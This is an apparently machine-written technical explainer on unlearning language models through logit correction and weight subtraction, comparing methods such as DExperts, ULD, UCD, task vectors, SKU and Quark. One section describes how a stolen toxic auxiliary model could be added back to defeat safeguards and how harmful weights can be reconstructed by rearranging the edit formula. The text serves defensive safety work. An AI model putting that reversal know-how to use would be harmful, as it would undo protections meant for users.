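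The slopes from the previous section show how this works. For the cross-entropy of the combined output, the slope with respect to the tuned copy's logit for token i is

α · (p′(i) − y(i))

where y(i) is 1 for the target token and 0 otherwise. The size of the push depends on p′, the combined probability, and not on what the small model would predict alone. In the burglary example with α = 1, one ascent step of size 1 would change the tuned copy's logits by −0.33, +0.24 and +0.09, because the combined probabilities at that point are still those of the main model. The small model thus learns the correction that the large one needs.

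*CPT* (2024) notes that earlier methods trained the small model to do well alone but used it only in combination with other models, so its training objective didn't match how it was used. Offset unlearning removes this mismatch but keeps the faults of whichever loss it uses. With gradient ascent, for example, the gradient on the tuned copy still grows as the harmful answer becomes less likely.

Huang and colleagues also point out the practical advantage that a developer can serve one large model to everyone and keep small tuned models for different unlearning requests or customers.

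### Imitating a retrained model

A developer who can't afford to retrain a large model can still train two small ones, one with the forget set and one without it. *UCD* (unlearning via contrastive decoding; Suriyakumar, Sekhari and Wilson, 2025) uses the difference between the small models to estimate how retraining would have changed the large one. Contrastive decoding was originally a way to improve text by favouring tokens to which a strong model assigns much higher probability than a weak one does.

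They begin with a small model that has never seen the forget set, then fine-tune one copy on the forget set and another on the retain set. Writing P for the main model's probabilities and A for those of the two small ones, the rule is

log P′ = log P − α · (log A_forget − log A_retain)

This is the DExperts formula, with the retain-trained copy as the expert and the forget-trained copy as the anti-expert. Given a prompt about Harry Potter, the forget-trained copy assigns much higher probabilities to names from the books than the retain-trained copy does, so the formula makes those names less likely. On an unrelated prompt, the two copies should give similar probabilities, so their effects should mostly cancel out.

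A more cautious version replaces the difference with zero wherever it is negative, so the correction can lower a token's score but never raise it. This version needs log-probabilities rather than raw logits, because adding a constant to one model's logits would change which differences are negative. Suriyakumar and colleagues found that it tends to work better when no clean small model exists and an imperfectly unlearned one is used instead.

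Merchant and Levy (2026), in *Divergence Decoding*, used the same linear formula but took more care over what the difference between the two auxiliary models captures. In the TOFU questions about invented authors, the retain set is about nine times as large as the forget set, so models trained separately on the two sets would differ for reasons unrelated to the forgotten authors. They therefore trained one auxiliary model on all the data and the other on everything except the forget set.

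Their rank-based rule sorts all tokens by how much higher the model trained on the forget set scores them than the other auxiliary model does, then sets the logits of the top k to minus infinity. In the burglary example with k = 1, this would remove the harmful token and leave refusal at 73% and the neutral remark at 27%. The rule ignores the size of the difference, so the result would be the same if the two models' scores for the harmful token differed only slightly.

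Unlike the linear rule, which leaves the main model's logits unchanged when the auxiliary models agree, the rank-based rule always removes k tokens, even on a harmless prompt where the largest differences are noise. Removing 20 tokens from a vocabulary of many thousands rarely matters, but removing 1,000 clearly made the model less useful on TOFU. Removed tokens also have a probability of exactly zero, so their loss is infinite, which breaks some tests. For those tests, Merchant and Levy instead set the logits of the k tokens to the kth largest original logit.

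The linear methods differ mainly in the training of their auxiliaries:

| Method | Model whose logits it adds | Model whose logits it subtracts |
|---|---|---|
| DExperts | Fine-tuned on non-toxic comments | Fine-tuned on toxic comments |
| Offset unlearning | Trained with an unlearning loss on the combined output | Untuned copy of the same small model |
| UCD | Fine-tuned on the retain set | Fine-tuned on the forget set |
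| Divergence Decoding | Fine-tuned on the retain set | Fine-tuned on the forget set, with or without the retain set |

### When the correction matches retraining exactly

Suriyakumar and colleagues give a condition under which UCD produces exactly the retrained model's probabilities. Suppose that the small models' difference is proportional to the large models' difference. That is, for a given prompt there is a positive number m such that, for every token i,

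log A_forget(i) − log A_retain(i) = m · (log P(i) − log P_retrained(i))

Their Proposition 1 states that some α, the same for all tokens, then makes the corrected model identical to the retrained one. The proof is to choose α = 1/m and substitute:

log P′(i) = log P(i) − (1/m) · m · (log P(i) − log P_retrained(i))

= log P_retrained(i)

If the auxiliaries are as large as the main model and are trained in the same way as the two large models, the correction with m = 1 and α = 1 recovers the retrained model. This has no practical use, because the developer would already have the retrained model.

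The algebra is trivial, so the result depends entirely on the premise. The proposition is also slightly weaker than what a developer needs, because it allows m to differ between prompts, while in practice a developer sets a single α for all of them.

The same substitution gives the error when the premise fails. Let d be the amount by which the main model's log-probability for a token exceeds the retrained model's, and let r be the actual ratio of the small models' difference to d. Before softmax, the corrected score differs from the retrained model's log-probability by (1 − αr) · d. In the burglary example, suppose a retrained model would have logits of 0, 2 and 1, which give the harmful token a probability of 9%. The right correction to that token's logit is −3. If the small models differ by 1.5, α = 2 is exactly right. But if they differ by only 0.75 on another prompt, the same α leaves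 the harmful token at 31%, and if they differ by 3, it lowers the token to 0.5%.

Suriyakumar and colleagues allow the ratio to vary. If it always lies between c₁ and c₂ for the tokens that unlearning should make less likely, they recommend choosing α between 1/c₂ and 1/c₁. They describe the whole argument as an initial intuition rather than a full explanation of why the method works.

Whether overshooting matters depends on the purpose. Merchant and Levy give the example of a bank that wants to test a trading strategy on the years before the 2008 financial crisis. The model should forget the crisis but still give a recession the probability that a well-informed person would have given it at the time, perhaps 20%. A model that gives a recession almost no probability would be as misleading as one that retains information about the crisis. For toxic text, they accept that a developer may reasonably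 suppress too much.

The proposition gives little guidance on behaviours such as insulting people, because there is no agreed retrained model to match. A developer who only wants fewer insults can use a weaker condition, that the auxiliaries differ on insulting tokens and agree on the rest, but then no theorem gives the right α.

### Whether small models change in the same way as large ones

The closest direct evidence comes from research on reasoning. Reinforcement learning can train a model to solve mathematics problems by rewarding correct answers. Ouyang, Zhu and colleagues (2025), in *RAST*, took the change in logits that this training had produced in a small model and added it to a large untrained one. They then measured how much of the benefit of training the large model directly this recovered, averaged over several mathematics tests:

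| Large model | Small model that supplied the change | Share of the benefit recovered |
|---|---|---|
| 32 billion weights | 14 billion | 84.8% |
| 32 billion weights | 7 billion | 63.4% |
| 14 billion weights | 7 billion | 83.9% |

Ouyang and colleagues also compared the logit changes token by token on solutions to 50 problems, using cosine similarity, which is 1 when two lists of numbers are proportional and 0 when they are unrelated. The more similar the changes were, the more of the benefit carried over. This fits the premise as an approximation between models of similar size, but counts against it when one model is several times larger. Cosine similarity ignores the size of the changes, so it can't show whether m stays constant from one token to the next. They also found that the base model already ranked over 95% of the trained model's tokens first. Reasoning training may therefore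 be an easier case than removing facts.

Khaddaj, Engstrom and Mądry (2025), in *Small-to-Large Generalization*, studied changes in training data, which are closer to unlearning. They trained models with 40 million to 760 million weights on ten datasets and measured their losses on six tests. Datasets that raised or lowered the small models' loss mostly did the same to the largest model's, even on some tests where the small models did no better than guessing. But on two question-answering tests, SQuAD and TriviaQA, the smallest models' losses were a poor guide to the largest model's. Agreement on individual SQuAD questions was also weaker than the averages suggested.

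This suggests that a very small auxiliary may fail to remove some facts. The large model may have learned a fact from the forget set that the small one did not, in which case the difference between the small models' logits contains nothing to subtract for that fact. However, the experiment compared losses on whole tests, and a correlation between losses does not show that differences are proportional for every token, which is a much stronger condition.

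Merchant and Levy's search for the best α offers an indirect check. If small models change in the same way as large ones, but less, then m is below 1 and the best α is above 1, and the best α should move towards 1 as the auxiliaries get larger. On TOFU, with a main model of 8 billion weights, the best overall score came at α = 1.5 with auxiliaries of 1 billion weights and at α = 1.2 with auxiliaries of 3 billion. By the proposition, m would be about 0.67 and 0.83 respectively.

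The pattern was different on the news articles of MUSE, another unlearning benchmark. For questions about the articles, the best α was 0.8 with the smaller auxiliaries and 1.0 with the larger ones, so m would have been above 1 for the smaller pair. One likely reason is that Merchant and Levy trained one auxiliary in each pair on only the forget set and the other on only the retain set, so the difference between them contained more than the effect of the forgotten articles. The best α therefore depends on how the developer trained the auxiliaries as well as on their size.

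Merchant and Levy also tried trigram models, which predict a word from counts of three-word sequences and are far simpler than neural networks. These worked surprisingly well against some memorised news text, at values of α around 10, but failed almost completely on TOFU. A trigram model can detect a passage that the main model is reproducing word for word, but it would probably do little to stop a chatbot from helping with a burglary, because that help can be phrased in many ways.

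This evidence supports proportionality as a rough rule for related models that are not too different in size, but none of these experiments measured the ratio for a harmful behaviour.

### Practical conditions

Logit correction doesn't need the main model's weights, but it does need its logits or log-probabilities at every step. In 2021, OpenAI's interface returned the 100 most likely tokens for GPT-3, and Liu and colleagues could apply DExperts to those. This access has become rarer. Users in the OpenAI forum thread *Logprobs deprecated for gpt-5 models?* report that the company has not offered log-probabilities for any of its reasoning models since o1-preview, and a later thread, *GPT 5.2 LogProbs support removed?*, gives the error message developers should expect from the GPT-5 series. Merchant and Levy suggest their method as a guardrail for models behind such interfaces, but they had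 to use the older GPT-4o-mini to judge some of their results because GPT-5-nano doesn't provide log-probabilities. The company that runs a model can still correct its logits, as can anyone who runs a model with public weights.

The models must also divide text into the same tokens. If token 500 is "knife" in one vocabulary and "butter" in another, subtracting their logits makes no sense. The simplest solution is to use models from one family. Merchant and Levy also built a mapping between vocabularies, which converts each auxiliary token to text and searches for that text in the main model's vocabulary. If there is no exact match, it shortens the text until it finds main-model tokens that begin the same way. They describe the results as close to those from same-family auxiliaries, but the best overall score on TOFU with the mapping was 0.59, compared with 0.78 for the ordinary linear rule.

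*Sampling from Your Language Model One Byte at a Time* (Hayase, Liu and colleagues, 2025) avoids the mapping by making every model predict bytes, the units in which computers store text. If the text so far ends in "hypot", the program finds all the valid ways to divide it into tokens, including those whose last token continues beyond the "t". It groups these by the byte that would come next and adds up their probabilities. The models then share the same small vocabulary of bytes, so their scores can be added and subtracted. Hayase and colleagues used this to apply the difference between a tuned and an untuned model from one family to a main model from another. Generation is slower because most tokens contain several bytes.

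UCD and Divergence Decoding also need a small model that has not learned the forget set. Suriyakumar and colleagues left out the Harry Potter task of MUSE because they had no version of Llama 2 that hadn't already been trained on the books. Harmful behaviour poses the same difficulty, since nearly every model trained on web text has been exposed to plenty of abuse. DExperts, however, needs only an expert that is less toxic than the anti-expert.

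The last condition is a suitable α. Developers usually find it by trying several values and comparing how much harm remains with how much else has suffered. Liu and colleagues chose 2.0 for toxicity and 3.2 for sentiment, where any further gain would have cost too much fluency. Suriyakumar and colleagues found that values below 0.5 left too much of the forget set in place on TOFU. Huang and colleagues trained their correction at α = 1 and then changed the value during generation. They asked about Hina Ameen, an invented author whom the model was supposed to forget and who writes about geology:

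| α during generation | Reply about her genre |
|---|---|
| 0.2 | Geology, in the wording of the training data |
| 0.5 | Geology, in slightly different words |
| 1 | Mythology, in fluent English |
| 2 | Broken English about a "historical Daker period" |
| 5 | Gibberish |

In this example, only the value used in training produced a fluent reply that didn't reveal the answer. *Advanced Black-Box Tuning of Large Language Models with Limited API Calls* (2025) likewise found, for a related method, that the weight on the logit difference should be the same in training and in use. It also warns that a large weight during training may lead the small model to rely on the large one's predictions, including its errors, and learn less from the examples.

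Even a well-chosen fixed α is a compromise between prompts that need a strong correction and prompts that need almost none. *On Giant's Shoulders* (2024) points out that ordinary logit arithmetic sets α before generation begins, and proposes adjusting it dynamically instead.

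## How reversing an unlearning loss produces a toxic reference model

Logit subtraction works best with an auxiliary model that scores unwanted text highly and gives every token the same score on other text. An unlearned model should do the opposite, failing on the unwanted text and doing well on everything else. Ji and colleagues therefore reverse the signs of an unlearning loss to train the auxiliary model in their method, unlearning from logit difference (ULD).

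### Changing the signs

Most gradient-based methods minimise

−L_forget + β · L_retain

Reversing both signs gives

L_forget − β · L_retain

| Term | Under the unlearning loss | Under the reversed loss |
|---|---|---|
| L_forget | Rises, so the model stops reproducing the forget set | Falls, so the model learns to reproduce it |
| L_retain | Falls, so the model keeps its other abilities | Rises, so the model loses them |

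If the forget set consists of harmful questions with harmful answers, the reversed loss produces a toxic reference model, which is trained to give those answers and to fail at everything else.

Subtraction should undo the harmful behaviour because, for a single small training step, it approximates unlearning. If unlearning and reversed training start from the same weights, their gradients are equal and opposite, so their first steps move every weight by the same amount in opposite directions. For a small step, the logits change roughly in proportion to the change in the weights. Subtracting the change in the toxic model's logits from the original logits therefore gives nearly the same result as one step of unlearning.

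The two procedures differ after more steps. The table returns to the word "idiot" after "You are such a", with steps of size 1 acting directly on the logits. One column shows gradient ascent on the main model. The other shows the effect of training a copy to produce the insult and subtracting the change in the copy's logits:

| Steps | Probability after ascent | Probability after subtraction |
|---|---|---|
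| 0 | 24.5% | 24.5% |
| 1 | 7.6% | 7.6% |
| 3 | 0.2% | 2.3% |
| 5 | 0.004% | 1.3% |

The copy learns by ordinary gradient descent, which slows as the insult becomes likely, so the correction grows more and more slowly. A developer who wants a stronger correction can raise the subtraction strength α without changing any weights.

Reversing the loss also gives the auxiliary model a known target on the forget set, which is the text itself. Ji and colleagues point out that nobody can say exactly which probabilities the main model should have after forgetting, because finding them would require a retrained model.

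### A uniform target for harmless text

Taken literally, the reversed loss has the same flaw as gradient ascent, because the term −β · L_retain has no lower bound. Training can raise the loss on the retain set indefinitely, which now damages the auxiliary model, including its knowledge of the harmful answers it is supposed to learn.

Ascent on the retain text also spoils the corrected output. Suppose the main model gives three tokens logits of 3, 2 and 1 after a harmless prompt, and the retain text continues with the middle one. Ascent might leave the auxiliary with logits of 0, −6 and 0. With α = 0.5, the corrected logits are 3, 5 and 1, and the middle token's probability rises from 24% to 87%. The corrected output would then tend to copy the wording of the retain set, and more so the longer the auxiliary trained.

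ULD avoids this by changing what the retain term measures. Ji and colleagues define the auxiliary's L_retain as minus the cross-entropy against a uniform distribution, which gives each of the V tokens in the vocabulary a probability of 1/V. The minus sign in this definition cancels the one from the reversal, so training minimises

L_forget + β · [−(1/V) Σ_i ln q(i)]

where q(i) is the auxiliary's probability for token i, and the bracket is averaged over positions in the retain texts. The token that really came next no longer appears in the retain term. The texts supply only the contexts in which the auxiliary should have no preference.

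The slope of the bracket with respect to the auxiliary's logit for token i is q(i) − 1/V. Minimizing the bracket therefore lowers the logits of tokens with probability above 1/V and raises those of tokens below it, until all the probabilities are equal. One step of size 1 would change logits of 3, 2 and 1 to 2.67, 2.09 and 1.24. The bracket can't fall below ln V, so neither part of the objective can decrease without limit.

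A uniform target is a bad choice for the main model on the forget set. Ji and colleagues tried it on TOFU, a benchmark about fictional authors. Even with a retain term, the resulting model resembled a retrained one less than the original model did. Training towards uniform probabilities removes the model's grammar along with the facts. The auxiliary never has to produce text by itself, so losing its grammar is acceptable.

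### Subtraction as a change of temperature

The retain term prevents the flattening that occurs when the auxiliary model makes the same predictions as the main model on harmless text. Software often adjusts the randomness of generated text by dividing every logit by a temperature, T, before softmax. A temperature of 1 leaves the probabilities unchanged, and higher values make them more equal.

If the auxiliary's logits match the main model's on a harmless prompt, then a_i = z_i and

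z′_i = z_i − α · z_i = (1 − α) · z_i

This equals sampling at a temperature of 1/(1 − α), so subtracting half of the auxiliary's logits doubles the temperature. For the earlier example with logits of 3, 2 and 1, the equivalent temperatures are:

| Subtraction strength α | Equivalent temperature | Probability of the top token |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 67% |
| 0.5 | 2 | 51% |
| 0.75 | 4 | 42% |
| 1 | Infinite | 33% |
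| 2 | None, because the order reverses | 9% |

An example with three tokens understates the damage, because a real vocabulary contains tens of thousands of bad options. If the right token has a logit of 12 and 30,000 others have a logit of 0, the right token has a probability of 84%. Doubling the temperature lowers that to 1.3%, so the model produces almost pure noise.

A toxic model trained without a retain term probably comes close to matching the original on harmless text. Ilharco, Ribeiro and colleagues (2022), in *Editing Models with Task Arithmetic*, fine-tuned GPT-2 Large on comments with high toxicity scores. The share of its output that a classifier marked as toxic rose from 4.8% to 57%, but its perplexity on Wikipedia text rose only from 16.4 to 16.6. The toxic model therefore still predicted ordinary text about as well as the original, though similar perplexity doesn't prove that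 the logits are equal.

Training towards a uniform output removes most of this overlap. If the auxiliary's logits shrink to a tenth of the main model's, even α = 0.75 raises the temperature only to about 1.08.

Ji and colleagues generated their test answers by always taking the token with the highest corrected logit. With α below 1, flattening alone can't change which token ranks highest, so these answers don't show how well the auxiliary avoids flattening. Flattening would have more effect on a chatbot that samples its tokens at random.

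### An auxiliary made from the main model

ULD builds the auxiliary from part of the main model, so both use the same vocabulary. For Llama 2, Ji and colleagues take the first 8 of its 32 layers and connect them directly to the output layer, which turns activations into logits. The auxiliary has just over a billion weights, compared with almost 7 billion in the full model.

Those copied weights all stay frozen. Training adjusts only the weights added by low-rank adaptation (LoRA), which adds the product of two thin matrices to a large weight matrix. A matrix with 4,096 rows and 4,096 columns has almost 17 million weights, whereas two thin matrices of width 32 have about 262,000 between them. ULD trains fewer than 20 million weights in total, which is enough because the auxiliary model only has to memorise the forget set.

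Ji and colleagues gave the retain term a weight of β = 6.5, so training mostly pushed the auxiliary towards a flat output. They subtracted the auxiliary's logits with a weight of α = 0.75 on TOFU and 0.5 on the Harry Potter books. Like DExperts, ULD filters out unlikely tokens before subtracting.

The method slows generation because the auxiliary model has to run for every token. Its layers started as copies of the main model's first eight, but the LoRA additions change their activations, so it can't reuse the main model's results. Ji and colleagues suggest running the two models in parallel.

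### Paraphrases and wrong answers

An auxiliary model that has learned only the exact wording of the forget set can't correct the main model's paraphrases of the same information. Ji and colleagues therefore had GPT-3.5 write two paraphrases of every question and answer in TOFU's forget set. They also had it write two wrong answers to each question and added these to the retain set, on which the auxiliary learns to give flat logits.

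The wrong answers limit what the auxiliary learns. Without them, it might give the forgotten answer to any question of similar form. They should also help the main model finish its sentences. The auxiliary has learned to be neutral about how a wrong answer continues, so the correction largely switches off once the main model has begun one.

To measure the effect of each addition, Ji and colleagues left them out in turn on the TOFU task of forgetting 20 of the 200 authors. Forget quality is the p-value of a test that compares the model with a retrained one, and above 0.05 the test can't reliably tell them apart. Model utility combines scores on the remaining authors, real authors and general facts. The overlap column shows how closely replies about forgotten authors matched the original answers, as a percentage:

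| Paraphrases | Wrong answers | Forget quality | Overlap | Model utility |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No | No | 10⁻⁷ | 13.7 | 0.53 |
| No | Yes | 10⁻⁹ | 43.8 | 0.63 |
| Yes | No | 0.51 | 12.7 | 0.55 |
| Yes | Yes | 0.52 | 42.4 | 0.62 |
| *Retrained model* | | 1.0 | 39.8 | 0.62 |

With the wrong answers already included, adding paraphrases raised forget quality from about 10⁻⁹ to 0.52. Part of this increase arises because the forget quality test also uses paraphrased answers, but the result still matters because a model that forgets only one wording has not forgotten much.

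With the paraphrases already included, adding the wrong answers hardly changed forget quality but raised the overlap from 12.7 to 42.4, close to the retrained model's 39.8. A retrained model gets the facts wrong but still uses the expected kind of sentence, so an overlap of 12.7 is a sign of excessive suppression, which forget quality alone would not have shown.

Adding the paraphrases and wrong answers made gradient ascent and NPO, which train the main model, perform worse. The reversed loss can use more examples of the unwanted text because the auxiliary model learns from them, whereas with gradient ascent, more examples can do more damage to the main model.

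ULD also depends much less on ordinary retain texts. When Ji and colleagues removed all of these and kept only the wrong answers, model utility barely changed, from 0.62 to 0.61, although forget quality fell from 0.52 to 0.22. They explain that the auxiliary was never trained on the knowledge that the main model should keep, so nothing has to protect it, but this is not quite right because the auxiliary's layers come from a model that was trained on all of it. Eight layers connected to an output layer designed for the thirty-second layer probably can't express much of that knowledge, which may be why a small retain set is enough.

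In the experiment on forgetting Isaac Newton, gradient ascent ended with the model repeating "Christmas". After ten epochs, ULD still produced correct answers about Aristotle and Geoffrey Hinton, but its answer about Newton was that he had never existed and was a fictional character. This answer is fluent but false, and a user might well believe it. Subtraction removed the correct answer without replacing it with an honest one such as "I don't know".

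### Subtracting a difference instead

Other methods keep the auxiliary model's ordinary abilities and cancel them with another model. DExperts trains its anti-expert only to lower the loss on toxic comments, which is the reversed objective with β = 0. It then subtracts the anti-expert's logits from those of an expert, which can be the main model itself. Where the two sets of logits match, they cancel and the temperature doesn't change.

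Eldan and Russinovich (2023), in *Who's Harry Potter?*, had already used this arithmetic for unlearning. They noted that it was unclear how to untrain a model on a book, but that "the reverse operation is straightforward". They trained a copy of Llama 2 further on the Harry Potter novels, until it completed "His best friends were" with "Ron Weasley and Hermione Granger" even without any mention of Harry. They then lowered the logits of tokens that this extra training had raised, using the formula

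z′ = z − α · max(z_reinforced − z, 0)

The correction lowers a token's logit only if the reinforced copy of the model scores that token higher than the original model does. Eldan and Russinovich used the corrected logits to choose new training labels, not to generate text directly.

They also described two cases in which subtracting the difference does not work well. In the first, the original model ranks "Ron" as the most likely next word and "Hermione" second, while the reinforced copy, which predicts the plot better, ranks "Hermione" first. Subtracting the difference then lowers the logit for "Hermione" only, so "Ron" becomes more likely, although both names come from the books. In the second, the original model already gives a name from the books such a high probability that further training hardly changes its logit, which leaves almost nothing to subtract.

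The same problem could be serious for harmful behaviour. If a chatbot already gives a harmful answer confidently, a toxic copy of it may have nearly the same logits, and a correction based on their difference will fail where it is most needed. ULD avoids this weakness by subtracting the auxiliary's full logits, but those logits must then be flat on everything harmless. A separate expert, as in DExperts, also helps, because its logits differ from the anti-expert's even where the main model's do not.

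Using two auxiliary models makes training simpler but generation more computationally demanding. Merchant and Levy train theirs with ordinary fine-tuning alone. They estimate that two auxiliaries with n weights each increase computation by a fraction 2n/N when the main model has N weights. Two auxiliaries of 1 billion weights each would therefore add 25% to the computation needed to run a main model of 8 billion.

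Huang and colleagues don't reverse the loss in offset unlearning, so their tuned copy learns to correct the main model rather than to produce the unwanted text.

### Subtracting the harmful model's weights

A developer can also subtract a harmful model's weights and never use its logits. Ilharco and colleagues call the change in weights from fine-tuning a task vector. If θ₀ stands for the original weights and θ_bad for the weights after training on toxic comments, the edited model has

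θ_new = θ₀ − λ · (θ_bad − θ₀)

They choose the scale λ by testing several values on held-out examples. The edited model runs at the same speed as the original and needs no auxiliary model. But the harmful model must have the same size and architecture as the original, whereas a logit correction can come from a much smaller model.

For one training step with λ = 1, subtracting the task vector is exactly gradient ascent. Over many steps, subtraction works much better because the harmful model is trained by gradient descent. When Ilharco and colleagues ran gradient ascent on the toxic comments, the model's perplexity on Wikipedia text rose from 16.4 to more than ten billion. Subtracting the task vector raised it only to 16.9.

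Weight subtraction has a problem similar to the temperature problem. In *Separate the Wheat from the Chaff*, Hu, Li and colleagues (2023) point out that even a model trained to write falsehoods needs grammar and a sense of narrative, so subtracting everything it has learned removes those abilities too. They train one set of LoRA weights on normal instructions and another on bad answers, and treat each row of these matrices as a vector. They use the direction halfway between each pair of corresponding vectors to represent what the two have in common, and remove the component along this direction from the bad vector before subtracting it.

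For example, suppose a row of the normal weights is (4, 3) and the matching row of the bad weights is (3, 4). Direct subtraction leaves (1, −1), which removes almost everything the two rows share. The shared part of the bad row is (3.5, 3.5), so subtracting only the remainder, (−0.5, 0.5), gives (4.5, 2.5). In experiments on truthfulness with one set of instructions, direct subtraction worked best at a scale of 0.2, and subtracting only the unshared part worked best at 2.0. Hu and colleagues make the convenient simplification that directions in weight space correspond to abilities. *Decomposing Task Vectors for Refined Model Editing* (2025) reports a similar difficulty with toxic task vectors on Llama 2, and removes the components they share with models trained on unrelated texts such as physics books and Roman novels.

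Liu, Dou and colleagues (2024), in *Towards Safer Large Language Models through Machine Unlearning*, train the harmful model more elaborately. Their method, selective knowledge negation unlearning (SKU), has three losses:

- the cross-entropy on harmful answers to harmful questions
- the cross-entropy on harmful answers to other questions, chosen at random, so that the model learns a wider range of harm
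- the KL divergence between the original model and the harmful one on normal prompts, which training is meant to increase

SKU then subtracts the whole change in weights, with λ = 1. If SKU used only the loss on matching harmful answers, this would be ordinary task-vector subtraction. Together, its three losses nearly reverse the three-part loss by Yao and colleagues, which raised the loss on harmful answers and kept the model close to the original on normal ones.

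The term for normal prompts is harder to justify with weights than with logits. A KL divergence is zero at the original weights and grows in every direction that affects the output. For small changes, equal steps in opposite directions raise it by about the same amount. If training moves the harmful model far from the original on normal prompts, subtracting that change should move the final model about equally far in the opposite direction. In ULD, making the auxiliary's output uniform protects the main model because subtracting the same value from every logit has no effect, but no such cancellation happens with weights.

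SKU would seem to work better with a harmful model that stays close to the original on normal prompts. The formulas in the SKU paper contain an extra minus sign that would keep the model close in this way, although the paper's stated aim is the opposite. *Exclusive Unlearning* (2026), which used SKU as a baseline, describes the third term as a retention objective. The argument from small changes may not hold for large ones, so experiments are needed to determine whether the term helps.

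The methods compare as follows:

| Method | Training on unwanted text | Training on harmless text | Correction |
|---|---|---|---|
| ULD | Lowers the auxiliary's loss | Towards uniform output | Subtracts the auxiliary's logits |
| DExperts | Lowers the anti-expert's loss | None for the anti-expert | Subtracts its logits and adds the expert's |
| Offset unlearning | Raises the combined output's loss | Optional retain term | Adds the change in a small model's logits |
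| Task vector | Lowers the harmful model's loss | None | Subtracts the change in weights |
| SKU | Lowers the loss on matching and random harmful answers | Away from the original output | Subtracts the change in weights |

### From invented authors to harmful answers

Ji and colleagues tested ULD on TOFU's invented authors and on the Harry Potter books, not on harmful behaviour. They mention controlling the sentiment of text and improving factual accuracy as future uses. DExperts and SKU do target harmful text, but neither trains its harmful model towards a uniform output. Using ULD to make a chatbot refuse to give burglary advice would therefore extend the method, and its results on facts don't guarantee that this would work.

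The derivation still holds because the loss does not depend on whether the forget set contains facts or threats, but the data are harder to prepare. Two paraphrases cover much of what anyone could ask about an invented author's birthplace, but very little of what a burglar might ask. The auxiliary model would need examples of many kinds of harm, in many styles, to recognise a new example.

The auxiliary model would also need many more examples of where to stay neutral. By analogy with the wrong answers in TOFU, these could include refusals and safe answers to the same harmful questions. They should also include crime novels, content moderation and police advice on locks, because an auxiliary that reacts to the subject of burglary would suppress them. Ji and colleagues acknowledge that suitable additions are hard to create even for different sets of documents.

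The auxiliary model's small size may be another obstacle. Eight layers were enough to memorise 400 question-answer pairs and their paraphrases. Distinguishing a threat from a quoted threat takes more understanding of context, and nobody has shown that a model with a quarter of the layers can do it.

### The danger of keeping a toxic model

A toxic reference model is dangerous to store because it is built to reproduce the behaviour the developer wants to prevent. A plain anti-expert or the harmful model in SKU may be a fluent assistant with no restraint, and anyone who steals it can use it on its own. ULD's auxiliary model should be less useful for other tasks, but it has learned to give harmful answers to harmful questions. *Auditable Unlearning for LLMs* (2026) notes that such methods leave the main model's weights intact. After ULD, both the main model and the auxiliary therefore contain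 the unwanted material.

A thief could also reverse the correction. Adding the toxic model's logits to those of a safer model makes harmful answers more likely, and Huang and colleagues cite earlier work that used unsafe models in this way to break the safeguards of safer ones. They say an advantage of offset unlearning is that it stores no sensitive data. But their two small models still encode which tokens to suppress, and subtracting the difference between their logits instead of adding it would make those tokens more likely.

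Methods that correct logits have to keep their auxiliary for as long as the system runs, so the developer has to protect it as carefully as the harmful data. Weight subtraction allows the developer to delete the harmful model after the edit. If the original and edited weights are both public, however, deletion achieves little. Rearranging the formula gives

θ_bad = θ₀ + (θ₀ − θ_new) / λ

so anyone who has both sets of weights and knows or guesses λ can reconstruct the harmful model, apart from rounding errors.

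## What experiments on harmful behaviour show

The closest direct comparison of the two approaches dates from 2021 and 2022, when DExperts corrected the logits of GPT-2 Large and Quark trained its weights, both to stop it from producing toxic text. GPT-2 Large, which OpenAI released in 2019, only continues text and had no safety training. The results are therefore mostly of historical interest now, but few later experiments compare the two approaches on the same model and prompts.

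### Toxic text from GPT-2

Liu and colleagues tested DExperts on 10,000 harmless-looking prompts from RealToxicityPrompts, a collection of about 100,000 sentence openings. The model generated 25 continuations of up to 20 tokens for each prompt. Google's Perspective API rated the toxicity of each continuation from 0 to 1, and a score of 0.5 or more counted as toxic.

*Quark* (Lu, Welleck and colleagues, 2022) changes the weights of the same model and uses the same test prompts. The model writes continuations of 85,000 training prompts, and Perspective API scores their toxicity. *Quark* sorts the continuations into five groups by score, puts a special token for the group in front of each text, and trains the model to predict the text that follows. A KL penalty keeps the model close to the frozen initial model. When the model is in use, the token for the least toxic group precedes every prompt.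 The model therefore learns from both good and bad examples, without gradient ascent.

The table gives the share of prompts with at least one toxic continuation in 25. Diversity is the number of different three-token sequences relative to the length of the text:

| Model | Prompts with toxic text | Perplexity | Diversity |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 Large | 52.0% | 25.5 | 0.85 |
| Non-toxic expert alone | 46.4% | 40.6 | 0.86 |
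| DExperts with anti-expert only | 19.1% | 52.0 | 0.73 |
| DExperts with both | 12.8% | 32.4 | 0.84 |
| Quark | 3.5% | 12.5 (GPT-2: 11.3) | 0.84 |

In DExperts, subtracting the toxic model (the anti-expert) lowered toxicity by 33 percentage points on its own, and adding the expert lowered it by only another 6. Generating text directly from the expert barely reduced toxicity. Subtraction alone also made the 25 continuations more alike and less fluent, and adding the expert reversed most of both effects.

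Quark left much less toxicity than DExperts, but its advantage in fluency is smaller than it looks. The Quark paper repeats the perplexity of 32.4 that Liu and colleagues reported for DExperts, but the two papers measured GPT-2 differently. Liu and colleagues gave it a perplexity of 25.5, and the Quark paper gives it 11.3. It is safer to compare each method with its own baseline, which shows that DExperts raised perplexity by 27% and Quark by 10%. The toxicity comparison has a similar weakness. Lu and colleagues copied the DExperts scores from the earlier paper and obtained their own from Perspective API in 2022, so Google may have changed the scorer in between.

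Quark also reduced toxicity on a kind of prompt it was not trained on. Given prompts for short stories, it produced toxic text for 1.8% of them, compared with 15.6% for DExperts and 61% for GPT-2.

DExperts took less data and computation to adapt. About 650 toxic comments and three minutes of training on one graphics processor were enough to match the strongest earlier method. Its auxiliary models also worked on GPT-3 Ada, whose weights Liu and colleagues did not have, and reduced the share of prompts that led to toxic text from 51.5% to 11.1%.

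### Opposite prompts for chat models

A chatbot has to answer requests, so stopping harm means more than avoiding rude words. Zhao, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *Adversarial Contrastive Decoding*, ran the same chatbot twice at each step, with opposite instructions in front of the user's request. They used soft prompts, which are lists of numbers that take the place of words and that training can adjust while the weights stay fixed. One prompt encourages the model to refuse harmful requests, and the other encourages it to comply with everything. The rule is

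z′ = z_safe − α · z_harmful

with α = 0.5. They tested seven models, most of them from 2023, on 500 harmful requests, and ChatGPT judged the answers. The average share of harmless answers rose from 71.4% with an ordinary written safety prompt to 92.4%. An "uncensored" Llama 2, which had no safety examples in its chat training, improved from 50.4% to 92.2%. Vicuna-13B, which was already fairly safe, improved from 92.2% to 97.2%. The method also helped against jailbreaks, prompts that try to talk a model out of its safety training. Under a well-known role-playing jailbreak, Mistral 7B's share of harmless answers rose from 21% to 75%.

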